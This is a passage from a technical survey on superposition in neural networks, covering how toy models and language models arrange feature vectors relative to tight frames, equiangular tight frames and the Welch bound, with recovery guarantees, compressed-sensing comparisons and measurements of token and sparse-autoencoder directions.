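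Going beyond 60 features makes some overlaps positive, which causes errors even when only one feature is active. Up to that point, storing another feature causes errors only when several features are active. Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for two features in one dimension, where each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing one feature and reading out the other as zero has an expected error of p, while storing both as an antipodal pair has an expected error of 2p², which is lower when p is below 1/2. This is probably why the ratio of dimensions to features stays at 1/2 for so long.

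Eight features in three dimensions must have some positive overlaps, but the size of the overlaps depends on the arrangement. A cube and a tight square antiprism both have D = 3/8. For each vector, the squares of the positive overlaps add up to 0.333 in the cube and 0.260 in the antiprism, so the antiprism has the lower error at unit length and zero bias. The antiprism's error is lowest at a height slightly below the tight one, at h² = 0.308, where the sum is 0.255 and D is 0.374. A trained antiprism could therefore lie very close to the 3/8 line without being exactly tight.

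### Leaving out one direction

With n features in n − 1 dimensions, we can describe an arrangement by the one input direction that the network does not store. The standard construction of a simplex removes the all-ones direction from the n standard basis vectors. If we remove the direction of another unit vector v instead, the Gram matrix is I − vvᵀ, so features i and j have inner product −vᵢvⱼ. Adding a multiple of v to the input x then leaves the stored vector Wx unchanged.

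For four features, leaving out (0, 0, 0, 1) discards the fourth feature. Leaving out (1, 1, 0, 0) puts the first two features in an antipodal pair and leaves the other two orthogonal to them. Leaving out (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a tetrahedron. The vectors are shorter than 1, and we can rescale them.

Elhage and colleagues argue that when features are equally important and equally sparse, the all-ones direction is the best one to leave out, because it corresponds to an input in which every feature is active, which is the rarest kind of input in a sparse dataset. But a network that leaves out (1, 1, 0, 0) also has no positive overlaps, so inputs with one active feature give no reason to prefer the tetrahedron to the pair.

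### Two active features

Inputs with two active features do break the tie. The figures here come from a direct calculation, not from a published experiment. Suppose that two active features have values x and y and overlap by −c. The first readout is ReLU(x − cy), which is too low by the smaller of x and cy. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of the two features together is

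2c²/3 − c³/3.

All other readouts are correctly zero. Averaging over the six pairs of features gives the third column of the table, and the last column gives the error when both active features equal 1.

| Four vectors in three dimensions | Pairs that overlap | Error, uniform values | Error, both values 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | all six, by −1/3 | 0.062 | 0.222 |
| Triangle and one orthogonal vector | three, by −1/2 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
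| Antipodal pair and two orthogonal vectors | one, by −1 | 0.056 | 0.333 |

With uniform values, the antipodal pair is slightly better than the tetrahedron. By the same calculation, one antipodal pair is better than the full simplex for every n ≥ 3, so the all-ones direction is not always the best one to leave out.

The reason is the cubic term. If the error depended only on c², the tetrahedron would be best, because a tight frame has the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps. But the ReLU keeps every readout at or above zero, so an overlap can lower a feature's readout by at most the feature's own value. This limits the error from an overlap of −1, especially when one of the two values is small. When both values are 1, the limit has no effect for any overlap down to −1, and the tetrahedron has the lowest error. The best arrangement therefore depends on how strongly features are active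 as well as how often.

Trained lengths and biases can also change which arrangement has the lower error. If every input had exactly two active features with uniform values, making the tetrahedron's vectors 12% longer would reduce its error from 0.062 to 0.036. Lengthening the antipodal pair would reduce the error only from 0.056 to 0.055, because the pair's vectors then overshoot whenever one of its features is active together with an orthogonal feature. In very sparse data, however, most non-zero inputs have only one active feature. Longer vectors cause errors on those inputs, so the best lengths stay close to 1 and the antipodal pair keeps its small advantage.

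### Lengths and biases beyond 2d features

When n exceeds 2d, lengths and biases matter even with one active feature. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when every input has a single active feature. It proves that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners and the right lengths and biases are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

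For a square, the vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero. For a pentagon, the best length is 1.17 and the best bias is −0.28, and for a hexagon they are 1.32 and −0.62. The negative biases cancel weak false signals, and the longer vectors compensate for the biases. With six features in total, the loss is 0.097 for a square that leaves out two features, 0.062 for a pentagon that leaves out one, and 0.048 for a hexagon. The features left out have small positive biases, which lowers the loss slightly.

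The hexagon therefore has the lowest loss of the three, although it consists of three antipodal pairs and so has a coherence of 1, above the Welch bound of 0.632 for six vectors in the plane. But Chen and colleagues never saw stochastic gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon. Training runs spent time near one critical point after another and could stay at the pentagon, so training doesn't necessarily reach the shape with the lowest loss.

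Unequal features distort the shape. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in the plane increasingly rare, the pentagon first stretched and then changed abruptly into two antipodal pairs, leaving the rare feature unrepresented.

### Why tight frames recur

The pentagon and the simplices have different overlaps but are all tight. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on capacity, which is the same quantity as the dimensionality Dᵢ. The paper proves that the capacities of all features sum to at most d. If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the total should reach d, which forces the vectors to form tight frames.

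A short version of the proof uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ, assuming that W has rank d. The denominator of Dᵢ is wᵢᵀFwᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), so Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

The upper limits on the right add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d. The capacities reach this total only if every non-zero wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features split into orthogonal blocks, and within each block F is a multiple of the identity. Each block is therefore tight, though its vectors need not have equal lengths. For example, the capacities of a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it add up to 3, the dimension of their space, although the five unit vectors together are not tight.

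The argument assumes that more capacity never increases the loss. Scherlis and colleagues show this for a different toy model, which has to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs and uses squares in place of the ReLU. In that model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, exceeds 3. A feature that is zero when inactive and uniform on an interval centred on zero when active meets this condition if it is active less than 60% of the time. Equally important features then each get d/n of a dimension, in one large tight frame.

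The ReLU model forms many small blocks instead. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this lets it vary the lengths of its vectors more freely, since each block can have its own scale. That cannot fully explain the case where all features are equal, because their vectors could then have equal lengths in one large block too. The signs of the overlaps are a more likely reason. Capacity depends only on squared overlaps, so three antipodal pairs and the icosahedral axes have the same capacity, but the ReLU model does better with the pairs.

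In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether ReLU networks use all their capacity. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions (d) and between 0% and 99% sparsity. The features' capacities always added up to nearly d, falling slightly shorter at high sparsity. Assuming the total is exactly d, they derive the same division into tight frames as Scherlis and colleagues. They also prove that if the total falls short of d by a small fraction ε, features that miss their individual upper limits by a fraction τ or more account for at most ε/τ of the sum of those limits. For example, if the total falls short by 1%, features at least 20% below their limits account for at most 5% of that sum.

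For a given number of vectors, a total capacity near d is better evidence that training has arranged them when d is larger. The capacities of 1,024 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions would add up to about 15.8, or 99% of the maximum. In 512 dimensions they would reach only about 67%, so a total near d is much better evidence there. It is still evidence only of tightness. Ivanov and colleagues note that, except for a simplex, tight frames with the same n and d can have different shapes, such as the cube and the square antiprism.

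## How many active features can an equiangular tight frame keep apart?

Squared error is an average over inputs, so an arrangement such as the antipodal pair can have low error and still confuse some inputs completely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a stricter test that keeps the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but lets x contain only zeros and ones. The readout passes if it is non-zero exactly where x is 1.

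This test ignores the size of the outputs. An output of 0.01 passes for an active feature and fails for an inactive one, although squared error would penalise the first far more. The test also leaves out weakly active features, which no fixed threshold could reliably tell from interference. Because W is given in advance, the results do not show whether training would find it.

### The worst case

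Suppose that any combination of up to k features may be active. If feature i is inactive, its readout before the ReLU is bᵢ plus the overlaps of wᵢ with the active features, and this must not be positive. The most dangerous input activates the features with the k largest positive overlaps. Let Pᵢ(k) be their sum. If feature i is active, up to k − 1 others are active with it, and the readout must stay positive. Now the most dangerous input activates the features with the k − 1 most negative overlaps. Let Nᵢ(k − 1) be the sum of their absolute values. The bias therefore has to satisfy

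Pᵢ(k) ≤ −bᵢ < ‖wᵢ‖² − Nᵢ(k − 1).

Such a bias exists exactly when

Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k − 1) < ‖wᵢ‖².

If this condition holds for every i, the readout passes for every input with up to k active features; otherwise, no choice of biases makes it pass for all of them. We can check the condition by sorting each row of the Gram matrix.

A simplex ETF has no positive overlaps, so the condition is (k − 1)/d < 1. With zero bias, it can handle up to d active features out of d + 1. No decoder could handle all d + 1, because the vectors then sum to zero. With d features active, though, the signal is weak, since each feature comes back as 1/d.

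Antipodal pairs do as badly as possible. Since N(1) is already 1, they guarantee only one active feature, however many dimensions there are.

### Why larger ETFs guarantee half as much

In a real ETF with more than d + 1 vectors, some overlaps are positive and others are negative. Positive overlaps can switch on an inactive feature and negative overlaps can switch off an active one, and a single bias has to prevent both errors. If a row of the Gram matrix has at least k positive and k − 1 negative overlaps, the condition for that row is therefore (2k − 1)μ < 1. With only negative overlaps it would be (k − 1)μ < 1, which allows about twice as many active features.

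Signs can never matter by much more than this factor of two. Let k′ be the largest k for which any k − 1 absolute overlaps in a row add up to less than ‖wᵢ‖². Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the true limit lies between ⌊k′/2⌋ and k′ for any set of vectors. The simplex reaches the upper end. Every real ETF with n > d + 1 is at the lower end, and since k′ = ⌈1/μ⌉ for an ETF, it guarantees exactly

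⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋

active features. This is about √d/2 when n is much larger than d, and about 0.7√d when n = 2d.

The strongly regular graph behind the ETF prevents us from making most overlaps negative by reversing some of the vectors. If we reverse vectors until all overlaps with wᵢ are positive, the graph fixes the number of negative overlaps in every other row, usually at close to half. If two rows had almost all their overlaps of one sign, the reversals that make the first row positive would leave the second almost entirely of one sign too, which contradicts that fixed number. So at most one row can be very unbalanced, and the other rows limit how many active features the frame can keep apart.

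Small ETFs guarantee only a few active features. The six icosahedral axes guarantee one, no more than the three antipodal pairs of the octahedron do. Even the 276 vectors in 23 dimensions, with coherence 1/5, guarantee only two.

### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

An ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions has μ = 1/7, so it guarantees that up to three active features can be separated from the inactive ones. With three active, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 5/7, so a bias of −4/7 separates them. With four active, the readouts of an inactive feature and an active one can both equal 4/7, so no bias works for every input.

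Yet in a figure by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, an ETF of this size recovers an input with six active features. They use a bias of −6/7 and multiply the outputs by 7/3 to bring them closer to 1. The figure shows only one input, so it is consistent with the guarantee, which covers all inputs.

That input is also unusually favourable. With six active features, no inactive readout can exceed 6/7, so the bias rules out false positives. But an active feature survives only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive. The vectors in this ETF sum to zero, so each has 21 positive overlaps and 28 negative ones. If the signs were otherwise independent, only about 2% of six-feature inputs would keep all six features. The same bias would also fail on some inputs with only two active features. If the two overlap negatively, both readouts are exactly 6/7 and the bias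 removes both features.

A bias of −4/7 does better. The table shows the share of inputs on which the ETF with this bias passes the test, and the share for 25 antipodal pairs, which have the same sum of squared overlaps. The ETF's values for four to six features are estimates that treat the signs as independent.

| Active features | ETF, bias −4/7 | Antipodal pairs, zero bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
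| 2 | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% |
| 4 | about 50% | 88% |
| 5 | about 30% | 80% |
| 6 | about 15% | 71% |

The antipodal pairs fail only when both members of a pair are active, which is uncommon. The ETF keeps features apart for every input with up to three active, but with more than three it does worse on average than the pairs. At this size, the better arrangement depends on whether rare failures are acceptable.

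### Random inputs

In larger spaces, low coherence helps with typical inputs too. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability k/n, so that k features are active on average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues choose a bias that subtracts the average interference and then another 1/2. For unit vectors, the readout of feature i before the ReLU is then

xᵢ − ½ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(xⱼ − k/n).

It has the right sign whenever the sum lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. The terms of the sum are independent with mean zero, and in a tight frame their variances add up to at most k/d. The typical interference is therefore about √(k/d), which can stay small even when k is nearly of order d. In the worst case, when all the overlaps have the same sign, the interference is about k/√d, and keeping it below a constant requires k to be at most of order √d.

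The proof has to cover all n features at once, which costs a logarithm. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray, shows that a tight frame of unit vectors recovers all the features with probability at least 1 − ε if

k ≤ d/(8 log(2n/ε)) − dμ/6.

The second term is small when μ is well below 1/log n. So k can be of order d/log n for any tight frame of low coherence, even if its angles are not equal. The full theorem extends this to frames that are nearly tight.

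This result explains why typical inputs can have many more active features than the worst case allows. But it does not account for the figure, because for 50 vectors in 25 dimensions the right-hand side is negative for any failure probability up to one half.

Even in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem is of little help. Sixteen of the Kerdock bases described earlier give 65,536 vectors, which form a tight frame with a coherence of 1/64. The worst-case criterion covers every input with up to 32 active features. For random inputs with a failure probability of 1%, the theorem allows an average of only 20. Its constants are conservative, and a direct estimate of the probabilities gives about 40. The gap between the worst-case and random-input limits becomes large only in much higher dimensions. With about a million dimensions and 16 times as many vectors, the worst-case limit √d/2 is about 500, while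 the random-input limit d/(8 log n) is nearly 8,000.

By 4,096 dimensions, two Kerdock bases can handle more active features than antipodal pairs can. With 8,192 features and failure allowed on 1% of random inputs, antipodal pairs can handle about 13 active features on average, because beyond that both features in a pair are active at once too often. The same kind of direct estimate gives about 90 for two Kerdock bases.

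### How much better than random vectors?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also apply the worst-case criterion to vectors with independent Gaussian entries. For n ≥ d ≥ 100, they prove that with probability at least 90%

⌊½√(d/log(40n²))⌋ ≤ k′ ≤ ⌈(3/2)√(5d)⌉.

The theorem's lower limit on k′ for random vectors is smaller than the ETF's k′ by a factor of order √(log n). The paper concludes that ETFs tolerate more active features, but these limits alone do not prove it. The upper limit is about 3.35√d, while an ETF's k′ is about √d when n is much larger than d, so the theorem allows random vectors to do better.

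Random vectors do worse. The k largest of n random overlaps are each about √(2 log(n/k)/d) or more, so their sum reaches 1 when k is of order √(d/log n). The logarithm in the lower limit is therefore necessary, and the upper limit is loose.

For 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, we can compare random unit vectors with the Kerdock bases. The last column comes from direct estimates.

| Vectors | Active features, every input | Average active features, 1% of random inputs fail |
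|---|---|---|
| 16 Kerdock bases | at least 32 | about 40 |
| Random unit vectors | about 7 | about 34 |

The theorem itself guarantees only three active features for Gaussian vectors of this size. The figure of 7 comes from adding up the failure probabilities over all choices of seven positive and six negative overlaps.

Careful design therefore gains a factor of four or five in the worst case, but only about 20% on typical inputs. Typical interference depends mainly on the sum of squared overlaps, which random vectors nearly minimise at this size. Exact equiangularity adds almost nothing, since a hypothetical ETF of this size would guarantee 33 active features and the Kerdock bases already guarantee 32.

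### Older guarantees from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse vector x from fewer measurements than x has entries. If the measurements are Wx, this is the toy model's decoding problem, though compressed sensing usually uses more powerful decoders and allows entries of any size and sign.

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, analysed two such decoders. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly picks the vector most similar to the part of the signal that is still unexplained and refits all the coefficients. Basis pursuit finds the representation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Tropp proved that both recover every signal with k active features if

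k < ½(1/μ + 1),

or, more generally, if μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1, where μ₁(m) is the largest sum of m absolute overlaps with a single vector. The criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues has the same form but separates positive from negative overlaps. For a real ETF with n > d + 1, the two conditions allow the same number of features, which is three for 50 vectors in 25 dimensions. For a simplex, Tropp's condition stops below (d + 1)/2, about half of what the ReLU readout achieves, because the readout can rely on the coefficients being zeros and ones.

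The single-step readout thus matches the classical guarantee for an ETF, but on an easier problem. Tropp's condition is also only sufficient, so the pursuit methods may succeed on inputs it does not cover. The limit for the ReLU readout is exact.

Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries*, studied a decoder closer to the ReLU readout, which computes all the inner products at once and keeps the largest. Their guarantee requires μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) to be less than the ratio of the weakest active coefficient to the strongest. If that ratio is 1/2, the guarantee for the ETF with μ = 1/7 falls from three features to two.

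By the Welch bound, 1/μ is at most of order √d once n is at least 2d, so guarantees based only on coherence cover at most order √d active features. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010) call this the "square root bottleneck" in *Why Gabor Frames?*. They got past it by considering most sets of active features instead of all of them, and proved that simple thresholding can then handle up to order d/log n active features when the coefficients have similar sizes. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011) proved related results for noisy measurements in *Two are better than one*. Mixon also helped prove the new theorem, and that proof follows the earlier work.

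Both papers require a small "average coherence", meaning that each vector's overlaps with the others must nearly cancel. The new theorem does not need this, because the bias subtracts each feature's average interference. This works only because the inputs are zeros and ones with a known frequency.

*Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (Candès and Plan, 2008) reaches the same order, d/log n, for the lasso, which fits the data while penalising the sum of absolute coefficients. The theorem also assumes that the coefficients have random signs, so it does not cover inputs of zeros and ones. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) shows that thresholding also tolerates small errors in the readout vectors, which matters when a decoder has to learn the feature directions from data.

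The limit of order √d for worst-case inputs comes from the readout, and a stronger decoder can exceed it in the same number of dimensions. As Shi and colleagues explain, basis pursuit can recover every k-sparse input from a number of dimensions of order k log(n/k), provided that every small group of vectors is nearly orthogonal as a group. Suitable random vectors have this property with high probability. Low coherence alone guarantees it only for groups of up to about √d vectors, so with basis pursuit, random vectors have a better proven guarantee than an ETF gets from its coherence.

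## Are the feature directions of trained networks close to the Welch bound?

Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so some of their token vectors must overlap. Random vectors have an average squared overlap close to the Welch minimum, so a similar average in a trained model doesn't show that training has arranged the vectors well.

### A toy model with unequal frequencies

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that these overlaps help to explain scaling laws, the empirical rules by which a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but made some features more frequent than others. Feature i was active with probability pᵢ and, when active, took a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In most runs, one feature was active on average. They fixed n at 1,000 or 10,240 and varied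 d.

They controlled superposition through weight decay. The networks stored at most about d features with positive decay and nearly all n with negative decay, which pulls the length of every feature vector towards 1.

When the network stores few features, most of the loss comes from those it leaves out. Each contributes 4pᵢ/3, since the mean square of its value when active is 4/3. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) with α > 1, the total frequency of all features after the first d falls roughly as d^(1−α), so the loss follows a power law only because the feature frequencies follow one.

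When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between the feature vectors. The squared overlaps of well-spread vectors average about 1/d, so for a fixed n the loss should fall as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the runs with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponentially decaying frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline.

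For power laws steeper than about α = 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as d^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues suggest that only about d²/2 features can keep their overlaps small and that the rest crowd together. The total frequency of the crowded features falls at this faster rate. But if the loss were the sum of the two groups' contributions, the slower 1/d term would dominate as d grows. They call the rule an observation because they have not solved the model.

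### How close the toy networks come to an ETF

In networks that stored every feature, frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and rare ones had shorter vectors. The number of long vectors was about d²/2, capped at n, and their average squared overlap was close to the square of the Welch bound. The value d²/2 comes from Gerzon's limit, which real ETFs rarely reach, so for most of the sizes tested the vectors can only approximate an ETF.

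The average squared overlap is weak evidence even for that. For 200 random vectors in 20 dimensions, its expected value is 0.050, and the Welch minimum is 0.045. The two are hard to tell apart on a graph that covers a wide range of d.

Liu and colleagues also ran a better test, which measured the variance of the absolute overlaps. This variance is zero in an ETF. In most of the trained networks, it was much smaller among the long vectors than among d²/2 random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When the frequencies were very unequal, it could be larger than for random vectors. Small networks can therefore learn something like an ETF when their features are about equally common, at least when the training rule also pushes the vectors towards equal length.

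### Token vectors in language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output matrix, which computes the score of every possible next token. They measured four families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). No token had a vector of length zero, so the models represent all their tokens in far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

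In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measured the overlaps between the input token vectors of 13 older models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the overlaps have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.054. The average squared overlap is therefore 0.270² + 0.054² ≈ 0.076, about 58 times 1/d. In the next larger GPT-2, which has 1,024 dimensions, it rises to 0.098, whereas it would fall if it scaled as 1/d. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so these figures also describe its output vectors. Across all 13 models, the average squared overlap is between 2.7 and 222 times 1/d.

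Much of this comes from a component that all the token vectors share, which doesn't affect cross-entropy. If all of GPT-2's token vectors contained the same share of it, removing it would reduce the average squared overlap to about 4/d. This rough estimate suggests that we should centre output vectors before comparing them with the Welch bound.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, examined the input vectors of dozens of open models and found that the models fall into two groups. In one group, the average overlap is clearly positive, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of these models use the same matrix for input and output. In the other, the overlaps cluster tightly around zero, much like those of the random vectors at the start of training. The main difference from the random vectors is a longer tail of positive overlaps, which comes from related tokens such as "cat",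 "Cat" and "cats". Placing such tokens close together is useful for a network, although it raises the coherence.

### The link to scaling laws

Liu and colleagues also measured the loss of the four model families on four collections of text. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a multiple of d^(−a), with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The best fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a = 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

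They connect this exponent to overlaps by supposing that the feature vector before the output matrix points exactly along wᵢ when token i comes next. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + Σ exp(⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩/‖wᵢ‖ − ‖wᵢ‖)), where the sum runs over all wrong tokens j. If the inner products are small, we can expand the exponentials. Liu and colleagues argue that the first-order terms depend on the data rather than the model's size. The second-order terms are squared overlaps, which fall as 1/d.

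A 1/d law is not evidence of an ETF, because random directions have the same average squared overlap and would give the same exponent. The fit also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because larger models usually have more layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

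Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, later gave depth and training time their own terms:

loss = a/d + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3) + constant,

where ℓ is the number of layers and τ is the training time, adjusted for the learning rate. They fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. The formula agreed with the data for Pythia and Chinchilla, though they call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes. If the formula holds, width accounts for a third of the reducible loss when a model makes the best use of its computing budget. Depth accounts for a sixth and training for half.

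### Leverage

Borobia and colleagues object to treating closeness to the Welch minimum as a sign of learned structure. They allow a separate readout for each feature, so they use the version of the bound for separate encoders and decoders. That version holds for every possible set of features, and they ask how close a given matrix W can come to it.

Suppose that W has rank d and that v is the readout for feature i, scaled so that ⟨v, wᵢ⟩ = 1. With F = WWᵀ, the squared responses of v to all n features add up to vᵀFv. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

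1 = ⟨v, wᵢ⟩² ≤ (vᵀFv)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ).

Statisticians call hᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ the *leverage* of feature i. The minimum of vᵀFv is 1/hᵢ, attained at v = F⁻¹wᵢ/hᵢ. The response to feature i itself contributes 1 to vᵀFv, so the least possible interference for that feature is 1/hᵢ − 1.

Leverage already appeared as the upper limit on a feature's capacity in the toy model, and the leverages of all features add up to d. The ratio of the least total interference to the Welch minimum is

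R = (Σ 1/hᵢ − n) / (n(n − d)/d).

For numbers that add up to d, the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal to d/n, and it is then n²/d. So R is 1 exactly when all features have the same leverage. The excess is

Σ 1/hᵢ − n²/d = Σ (hᵢ − c)²/(c²hᵢ), with c = d/n.

R therefore measures how unevenly the features share the space. The division by hᵢ gives the most weight to features with very little leverage.

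For the three vectors at 120°, F is 3/2 times the identity, so every leverage is 2/3. The least total interference is 3 × 3/2 − 3 = 1.5, which equals the Welch minimum, so R = 1. If the vectors are instead (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once, the third feature has a dimension to itself and a leverage of 1, while the two identical features share a dimension and have a leverage of 1/2 each. The total interference is then 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 2, so R = 4/3.

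If we add a second copy of (0, 1), all four leverages are 1/2 and R returns to 1, but no readout can distinguish either feature from its copy. Borobia and colleagues use examples like this, made of any number of copies of an orthonormal basis, to show that a set can reach the minimum and still be useless for telling features apart.

Random vectors also have nearly equal leverage in high dimensions, since none of them is favoured over the others. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random sets with 4.5 to 85.3 times as many vectors as dimensions, and R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. R is this close to 1 partly because the readout is adjusted. At n = 4.5d, the raw squared overlaps of random vectors average about 29% more than the Welch minimum, but the best readout removes almost all of this excess.

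### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

Tokens are only one candidate for a model's features. To find others, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few directions at a time. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the common TopK version, in which an encoder computes a coefficient for each direction in a large dictionary and sets all but the K largest to zero. The decoder then multiplies the remaining directions by their coefficients and adds the results. The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix, and researchers treat them as estimates of the model's features.

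Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length 1 and computed R for 24 released sparse-autoencoder decoders and 16 released weight matrices from a language model. Every matrix had a higher R than a random set of the same shape, with values from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Even with the best linear readout, the trained directions interfere more than random ones, though by at most about 20%.

R depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In the language model Qwen3-8B, R was 1.2018 at layer 17 but 1.0178 at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, R hardly changed when the dictionary grew from 5.3 to 85.3 times the number of dimensions.

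Borobia and colleagues tested whether training an autoencoder makes leverage uneven whatever the data. They used a released set of autoencoders trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of it with random weights, with the same method and at the same ten layers. R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and higher at every layer for the trained model. The trained model's extra unevenness therefore seems to come from what it has learned. This is the only such pair they know of, so the conclusion rests on one small model.

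They also calculated, for each matrix, a number of active features at which at least one feature is guaranteed to become undetectable by any threshold on a single inner product. This number was 4 to 40 lower for the released matrices than for random sets, which is consistent with the result for R. But it describes a worst case, and it is not independent evidence because it depends on the same leverages as R. They did not test whether either measure predicts how well a dictionary works in practice.

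Some dictionary entries may never be active. They still affect the leverage of the other entries, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different values of R. The directions may also be poor estimates of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random ones scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

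Miller and colleagues show that a dictionary's directions can overlap less than they do after ordinary training. They continued training an autoencoder with 65,536 directions for the language model Gemma 2 2B and added a penalty on squared overlaps. The overlaps were largest without the penalty and fell as it increased. After they adapted the language model to each version of the autoencoder, its accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between versions.

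### Four hundred small networks

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to see what determines the arrangement. Some minimised the squared error (L²), and others the fourth power of the error (L⁴), which penalises large errors much more heavily. The table compares them with untrained random vectors when there are twice as many features as dimensions. The last three columns give the *frontier*. A threshold on the best inner product can detect every feature, whichever k features are active, exactly when k is below the frontier.

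| d | R, L⁴ | R, L² | R, random | Frontier, L⁴ | Frontier, L² | Frontier, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0006 | 18.6 | 1.0187 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 25.0 | 1.0099 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 29.9 | 1.0049 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 32.3 | 1.0025 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

The L² networks have high values of R largely because their feature vectors have very different lengths. A feature with a very short vector has almost no leverage, so its 1/hᵢ is huge. This fits related experiments that Shi and colleagues describe, in which networks trained with squared error handled half the features and dropped the rest. The dictionaries' vectors are scaled to length 1, so unequal lengths don't raise their R.

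The L⁴ networks are barely distinguishable from random vectors by R alone, but their frontier is one or two active features higher. When Borobia and colleagues froze random feature vectors and trained only the readout, the frontier stayed slightly below that of untrained networks. The gain therefore comes from rearranging the feature vectors.

This gain relative to random vectors shrinks from 42% at d = 50 to 18% at d = 400. Borobia and colleagues can't tell whether the shrinkage reflects a real limit or results from training every network for the same number of steps. The networks all learned one family of artificial tasks, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a language model.

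### Statistics that could reveal an ETF

The absolute overlaps of an ETF differ from those of random vectors much more in their spread and maximum than in their mean square. The table shows this for 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The first row is hypothetical because no real-valued ETF of this size exists, but 16 of the Kerdock bases come close to one.

| Vectors | Average squared overlap | Mean absolute overlap | Standard deviation of absolute overlaps | Maximum |
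|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical ETF | 0.000229 | 0.0151 | 0 | 0.0151 |
| 16 Kerdock bases | 0.000229 | 0.0146 | 0.0038 | 0.0156 |
| Random | 0.000244 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | about 0.10 |

The largest overlap of the random vectors is more than six times that of the ETF. The maximum alone can be misleading, because a single pair of near-duplicates raises it to almost 1 even if the other vectors are nearly equiangular. The standard deviation would still be low in that case because it depends on all pairs. A histogram of the overlaps would also show small ETFs in separate subspaces, such as the toy model's tetrahedra, as one peak at 0 and another at 1/3.

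None of these studies reports an ETF in a large language model. Liu and colleagues computed the variance of the absolute overlaps for each language model, but used it only to obtain the average squared overlap. They made the comparison with random vectors only for toy networks. The available evidence suggests that the feature directions of language models don't form an ETF. Related tokens have large overlaps, the directions in the released dictionaries are spread less evenly than random vectors, and the overlaps between the class means that Wu and Papyan measured for next-token prediction varied more in larger models.

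## Do neural collapse and superposition share a cause?

Regular simplices appear in collapsed classifiers and in toy models of superposition, but the two kinds of network do different jobs.

| | Collapsed classifier | Toy model of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Classes | Features |
| Active at once | Exactly one | None, one or a few |
| n and d | n ≤ d + 1, often n far below d | n > d |
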